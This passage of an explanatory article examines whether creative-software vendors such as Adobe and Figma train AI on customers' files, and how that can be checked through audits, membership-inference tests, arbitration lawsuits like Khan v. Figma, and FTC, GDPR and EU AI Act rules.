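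A photographer on deadline might straighten a tilted picture of a flooded street without noticing that the crop extends slightly past one corner and that Photoshop has filled the gap with generated water. The Times would then have a partly generated news photograph, with a label saying that AI had modified it. A reader who found the label couldn't tell from it whether AI had filled a corner or removed a person.

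Deleting a layer made with AI may not remove the label. Januschewsky cites users on Adobe's forum who did this and found that the label remained.

The Times doesn't object to labels in general. In 2019 it was a founding partner of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the project that led to Adobe's labeling system. Times readers need to know when a photograph contains generated material, but an alarming label on a barely altered photograph could make them wrongly distrust it.

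Photographers can comply by staying on Photoshop 2026, while still paying Adobe. Generative tools in that older version may also add a label, so staying on it doesn't guarantee a file without one. Photographers who do this are avoiding only one version of the program, and only for one client's work.

The instruction also shows how much influence a client has. A photographer who had ignored years of arguments about AI might change versions that day to keep working for the Times. Clients differ on AI, though. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, about a third of respondents had clients or bosses who encouraged generative AI, about a third had clients or bosses who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Some clients who discouraged it were worried about copyright or confidential work. A vendor that loses those clients' trust could lose many users who have no strong opinion about training.

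### Distrust of data use and distrust of the tool

The illustrator who dropped Adobe was worried about how the company would use a client's files, while the Times was worried about how Photoshop would alter a photograph. If Adobe could prove that it had never trained on a private file, the illustrator might return, but a Times photographer still wouldn't know which tools added generated material. A clear warning before each generative edit could help with that, but it wouldn't address the illustrator's concern about client files.

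Some of Adobe's critics want a way to turn generative AI off. In *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe*, Foley (2026) treated the Times's instruction as a problem of trust and asked whether Adobe would provide "the switch". Shibu had earlier reported that Adobe had no plans for AI-free versions of its programs. Such a version would give Palmer the editing tool he wanted, but it wouldn't change how Adobe used files in its cloud.

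Procreate avoids both problems, so we can't infer from its popularity which one matters more to artists, or whether they choose it for other reasons, such as its brushes.

Many professionals have a third objection, that generative AI competes with them for paid work. Better training data and clearer tools would not address this. Among the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 80% believed they were competing with generative AI, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn money.

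## Whether a promise not to train can be checked and enforced

Customers can't see which files a company uses to train a model, so the illustrator who dropped Adobe over a client's files couldn't check Adobe's promise. Someone who doubts a vendor's integrity needs to know how a breach could be discovered and what would then happen to the vendor.

| Assurance | Example | What could reveal a breach | What could follow |
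|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Adobe's denials before June 2024 | A leak, a lawsuit or an investigation | Bad publicity, perhaps a deception claim |
| Clause in consumer terms | Adobe's promise since June 2024 | A leak, a lawsuit or an investigation | A contract claim, often in private arbitration |
| Negotiated contract | A bank's agreement with a design platform | The vendor's records, if the bank may inspect them | Damages, cancellation, or deletion if the contract requires it |
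| Outside audit | An auditor compares training records with customers' settings | Mismatches in the records | A critical report and perhaps contract claims |
| Offline software with open code | Krita or Blender | Anyone who reads the code or monitors its connections | Users can remove the code; damages are unlikely |

A promise in the terms of service is stronger than a public statement because it gives customers a contract to rely on, but the vendor can usually revise it. A large customer, unlike most freelancers, can negotiate terms that the vendor can't change alone. Terms.Law's *Figma and Salesforce Sued Over AI Training Data* (2025), a commentary on a legal blog, recommends separate permissions for providing the service, improving it and training general models. It also suggests giving customers a right to information about training sources and a way to exclude their work from later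 models.

### Software that users can check themselves

Krita users can disconnect from the internet and keep painting. They can also run a network monitor, which lists the servers a program contacts and how much data it sends. If Krita uploaded a 200-megabyte painting, the monitor would show a large transfer.

Users can also monitor the network traffic of Procreate and the desktop version of Affinity, even though they can't read the code. But programs usually encrypt what they send, so the monitor shows the size of a transfer and not its contents. A small preview of a painting could look like an update check. Photoshop is harder to monitor because it has many legitimate reasons to go online.

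Open code helps with the harder cases because a programmer can look through it for any instruction that uploads a picture. Illustrators who can't read code benefit when someone else checks it. The downloaded program could still differ from the published code, so a careful checker would build the program from that code and compare the result with the download.

Krita's users probably couldn't recover money for a breach, because open-source licenses generally disclaim liability. But they could remove the code that uploads their work and distribute a version without it, which would stop the uploads sooner than most lawsuits would. This wouldn't protect a file that someone later uploads to another company's cloud.

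### What an auditor could find

Many software companies already pay for security audits. For a SOC 2 report, for example, an accounting firm examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. The report can reassure customers that strangers can't easily open their files, but the auditors don't normally trace which files were used to train a model.

An auditor checking a promise not to train would need a list of the files used in each training run and a record of every team's training setting at the time. Figma ran more than 10,000 training jobs in 2025, according to AWS, so the auditor would probably examine a sample. If 100 of those jobs had used forbidden files, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If ten had, the sample would miss all of them about 74% of the time. A clean report would therefore be good evidence against a widespread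 breach but weak evidence that no one had trained on a particular freelancer's files.

The auditor would also have to make sure the vendor hadn't left any jobs off the list. No audit of this kind appears to be public for Adobe, Figma, Canva or Autodesk.

Simpler information sometimes becomes harder for customers to find. In March 2026 Figma removed from its terms a link to the list of outside companies that process customers' data, according to ConductAtlas' *Arbitrator Has Exclusive Authority on Arbitrability* (2026). The list may still be elsewhere on Figma's site.

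### Testing a model for a particular work

A customer who suspects a breach might look for evidence in the model. In a *membership inference* test, a researcher checks whether a model handles a work unusually well. With many image generators, the researcher adds random noise to a picture and measures how accurately the model removes it. A small error suggests that the model may have trained on the picture, although some pictures are easy to restore anyway.

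These tests are unreliable for individual works. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that existing tests on large language models did barely better than guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method that involved training many comparison models. When they compared a text the model had trained on with one it hadn't, their test ranked the pair correctly less than 70% of the time under practical conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies tested text models, so the figures aren't error rates for Figma's or Adobe's products.

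Testing a whole collection works better, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Dubiński and colleagues (2025) reported that 70 pictures could be enough to show, with more than 99% confidence, that an image generator was trained on a collection. Their method needs comparable pictures that the model never trained on, and more access to the model than a customer normally gets. An illustrator with a large portfolio might have such pictures, but would probably need a court or the vendor's cooperation to get that access.

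The strongest evidence that a developer trained on a work is a copy of it produced by the model. Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to extract 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images from Stable Diffusion, generating 500 pictures for each. They recovered about 100 near-copies, or roughly three for every 10,000 images. All of the images were in the training set, so failing to extract a picture is almost no evidence that a developer left it out.

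Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that even a positive result on most membership tests can't prove a work was used, because researchers rarely have a suitable set of unused works to calculate the rate of false alarms. They saw more promise in planting random markers before training. A designer could generate 1,000 random codes, pick one at random and hide it in many Figma files. If that code then scored highest of the 1,000 on a membership test of a later model, the chance of this happening by luck would be only one in 1,000.

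The designer would need a way to measure how well the model predicts each code, which ordinary design tools don't provide. Figma's de-identification might also remove the code before training. If the designer had also put the code in a public file, a positive result wouldn't show which copy Figma had trained on. For private work, the vendor's own records would usually be far better evidence than any test on the finished model.

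### Khan v. Figma

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records. Raza Khan, a startup founder, sued Figma in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 and sought to represent other subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025) quotes the complaint's claim that Figma "never asked its customers for permission". Khan alleged that Figma had automatically enrolled them in training after promising for years not to use their data for its own purposes.

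LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training* reports that Khan accused Figma of stealing trade secrets and illegally accessing customers' data. Most other lawsuits over AI training are mainly about copyright. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so an unreleased app design could qualify. But Figma could argue that a customer who left content training on after the company's 2024 email hadn't taken such steps.

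Khan valued the users' intellectual property at "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". Even if that figure were right, it wouldn't measure their loss, since they still own their designs and can keep using them. He asked for an unspecified sum and a permanent order against using AI models that violate customers' rights. The order might matter more to Figma than the money if it covered models it now relies on.

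Figma denies training on customer data without "explicit authorization", but the denial doesn't make clear whether Figma counts an unchanged default setting as authorization. The dispute may depend on the answer.

The court didn't get that far, because in May 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sent Khan to *arbitration*, where a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge. Breyer held that Khan had agreed to terms that let the arbitrator decide even whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026).

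Lawyers call this a *delegation clause*. The version in Figma's terms of 5 May 2026 gives the arbitrator "exclusive authority to resolve all threshold arbitrability issues", though Khan may have accepted different wording. Because of the clause, Breyer didn't decide whether Figma had trained on Khan's files or had permission to. Figma won only on who should hear the case, so the order isn't evidence that the company kept its promises.

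An arbitrator can order Figma to produce records, but the public may never see them. The arbitrator's decision also wouldn't bind Figma in a dispute with another customer. A separate case may cost too much for a freelancer whose likely award is small, as Gerald Carter found when he gave up his last claim against Adobe.

Switching vendors might not help, because ConductAtlas found delegation clauses at 211 of the 352 platforms it checked. Adobe's terms contain one too, along with a ban on class actions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2026), in a case about subscriptions, not AI. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Binding Arbitration for Disputes* (2026) lists Figma as still requiring arbitration in September 2026.

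### What has happened since the order

Figma told investors on 14 May that it wasn't a party to any legal proceeding likely to have a material effect on its business, and it had recorded no material liability for legal matters at the end of March (Figma, 2026). This estimate of its financial risk could be right even if Figma had wronged Khan, because an award to one customer might be tiny compared with its revenue.

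In June two law firms, one of which represented Khan, advertised for people who had held a Starter or Professional account before 15 August 2024, the day content training was due to start. The paid advertisement, published by Waite (2026), says that attorneys are "actively investigating claims", but it repeats the allegations without adding evidence. The firms may be gathering clients for many separate arbitrations, which can pressure a company because it often has to pay much of the cost of each. No decision on the facts had become public by late 2026.

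Customers sometimes avoid arbitration. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that X.ai hadn't formed a valid contract with a user of its Grok chatbot. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes the ruling to the design of the sign-up screen. Designers who never properly accepted a vendor's terms could make the same argument.

California law may offer another route. In October 2025, a state appeals court ruled that a claim against the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, brought by an unrelated plaintiff also named Khan, could stay out of arbitration because it sought to stop allegedly deceptive disclosures to the public (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). A Figma customer might similarly ask a court to stop a misleading statement about training. Winning would correct the statement, but the customer might not receive any money or have their work removed from a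 model.

### When the vendor changes the terms

Khan's case depended on the terms he had accepted. It can be hard to tell which terms former users of a service accepted.

The photo-hosting service Photobucket still held many former users' pictures years after they had left. In 2024 it emailed them to ask whether to keep or delete their accounts. *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that anyone who clicked a link, even the one for deleting an account, reached new terms. The terms let Photobucket derive biometric information, such as face measurements, from the photos for AI purposes unless the person opted out within 45 days. Photobucket says it never went ahead with this.

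Former users sued, alleging that Photobucket had illegally used more than 13 billion photos to train AI. On 10 March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer, in Colorado, reached different conclusions about who had accepted the new terms:

- Pierce had agreed to the 2008 terms and last logged in in 2014. Those terms treated "continued use" as acceptance of any changes. The judge held that leaving photos on the site for a decade wasn't continued use, so the 2024 terms didn't bind him.
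- Cumming had agreed to the 2013 terms and hadn't used the site since that year at the latest. They didn't bind her either, for much the same reason.
- Niki Hughes had agreed to the 2006 terms and last logged in no later than 2011. Her terms advised users to check the website periodically for changes. The judge held that the 2024 terms bound her because she hadn't opted out.
- Mr. Hughes had no account, but Ms. Hughes had uploaded photos of him. The terms didn't bind him.

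Goldman, a law professor, couldn't find a meaningful difference between Pierce and Ms. Hughes, since Pierce's terms also included an instruction to review them regularly. He's right that few people would check a website they had abandoned 13 years earlier.

The ruling still gave Photobucket much of what it wanted. Brimmer held that the plaintiffs could seek court orders, such as one to stop the conduct, but not damages. He sent part of Ms. Hughes's case to arbitration and, as Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) reports, paused the other plaintiffs' claims until the arbitration finished, including those of people who had never accepted the new terms.

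The reasoning about Pierce is a problem for Figma, which told customers in 2024 that keeping their files on its servers was one way of accepting its new terms. A designer who stopped using Figma in 2022 could argue, like Pierce, that leaving files there wasn't agreement. But Figma stated its rule in the email announcing the change, and Goldman notes that the Ninth Circuit, another federal court, recently allowed a company to bind users through emailed notice. The Ninth Circuit's decisions apply in California, where Khan sued. Someone who kept working in Figma after the email would also have a much weaker argument.

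A newer case raises the opposite question of whether a company's change to its terms can count against it. On 12 August 2026, Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, announced an opt-out from AI training. A streamer sued Twitch and Amazon eight days later. According to *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training* (Stanciuc, 2026), the complaint alleges that Twitch rewrote its license on the day of the announcement. The old clause let Twitch use streams in connection with "monetizing the Twitch Services", while the new one covers the business of Twitch and its affiliates, which include Amazon.

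The streamer argues that the changes "are themselves evidence" that the old terms didn't allow the training. That seems plausible when a company suddenly adds a broader permission. But companies also rewrite terms to clarify permissions they already had, and a court that treated every revision as an admission would discourage such clarifications. Adobe's 2024 rewrite helped customers partly by replacing vague wording. In either case, a customer who saved the old terms could more easily show what they had agreed to.

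### What US regulators can do

An arbitration agreement between a vendor and a customer doesn't bind the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even when customers have agreed to arbitrate.

In February 2024 the FTC warned companies that quietly and retroactively amending their terms to use existing data for AI training could be unfair or deceptive. This was guidance and created no new rule, but the law behind it remains in force. The warning also had a precedent in 2004, when the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, an educational company that had promised not to share customers' personal information and then changed its policy. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' active agreement before applying such changes to information it already held.

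Figma emailed customers more than six weeks before its 2024 change, so the change wasn't surreptitious. But customers had uploaded their older files under the earlier terms, and Figma left it to customers to opt out. If Figma had promised not to train on those files, as Khan alleges, the Gateway case would support asking customers for active agreement. The FTC would still have to show that Figma made the promise, and that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone relied on the promise.

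The agency has also made companies delete models. Its closest precedent for creative software is Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about facial recognition, kept photos after people deactivated their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. In 2022 the FTC got WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to accept a similar requirement in a case about children's data.

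Deletion takes away what a vendor gained from the training, so it may deter the vendor more than a small payment would. But it doesn't undo a disclosure, and a freelancer can't order deletion or make the FTC investigate. No such order is publicly known against Adobe, Figma, Canva or Autodesk. The US government sued Adobe in 2024, but the suit was over subscriptions.

### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. This includes a client's portrait or a named colleague's comment, but normally not an interest rate in a bank's unreleased app, even if that rate is a valuable secret.

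Under the GDPR, a vendor needs a legal basis to train on personal data. One is consent, which requires a clear action by the user. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so a vendor couldn't claim consent from users who left a Figma-style default unchanged.

The vendor would more likely rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how to apply it to AI. The company must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that people's rights don't outweigh it. That last requirement depends partly on how people could reasonably expect their data to be used.

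Suppose a photographer uploads a client's wedding pictures to an editing service that trains on them by default. Improving editing tools may be a legitimate interest, but the service would find it harder to show that it needed the wedding pictures if licensed ones worked nearly as well. The guests may not know that the photographer uses the service, so they would hardly expect it to train on their faces. They also have a right to object, but that right is of little use to people who don't know about the training.

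A German court was more favorable to AI developers in May 2025. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on adult users' public posts and refused to block the training. Private files differ in an important way, because people reasonably expect them to be used for fewer purposes than public posts.

European regulators can stop unlawful training and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board said they could also order the deletion of a dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to say expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. The existing test applies unless lawmakers adopt that change. No creative-software vendor is publicly known to have been penalized for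 training on customers' files.

### Training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of what they trained on. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, a developer lists its main sources, including large public datasets and the websites it collected the most material from. It must also state whether it trained on data from people's use of the model or its other products, and describe those products.

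The last requirement is the most useful for customers. If a vendor promised not to train on private work but reported training on data from its cloud storage, journalists and regulators would have a contradiction to investigate. But a "yes" wouldn't always mean a vendor had broken its promise. Figma could truthfully say that it had trained on data from its platform if it had used only public Community files. The summary also wouldn't list individual customers or files.

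Some creative tools may not be covered. Commission guidance generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A small model that only names Figma layers would probably fall outside the rule, as would a small language model like Adobe's SlimLM. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on the duty only if it changes the model enough. The Commission suggests setting that threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model.

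The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then, including the first Firefly models, have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fines against creative-software vendors under the rule are publicly known.
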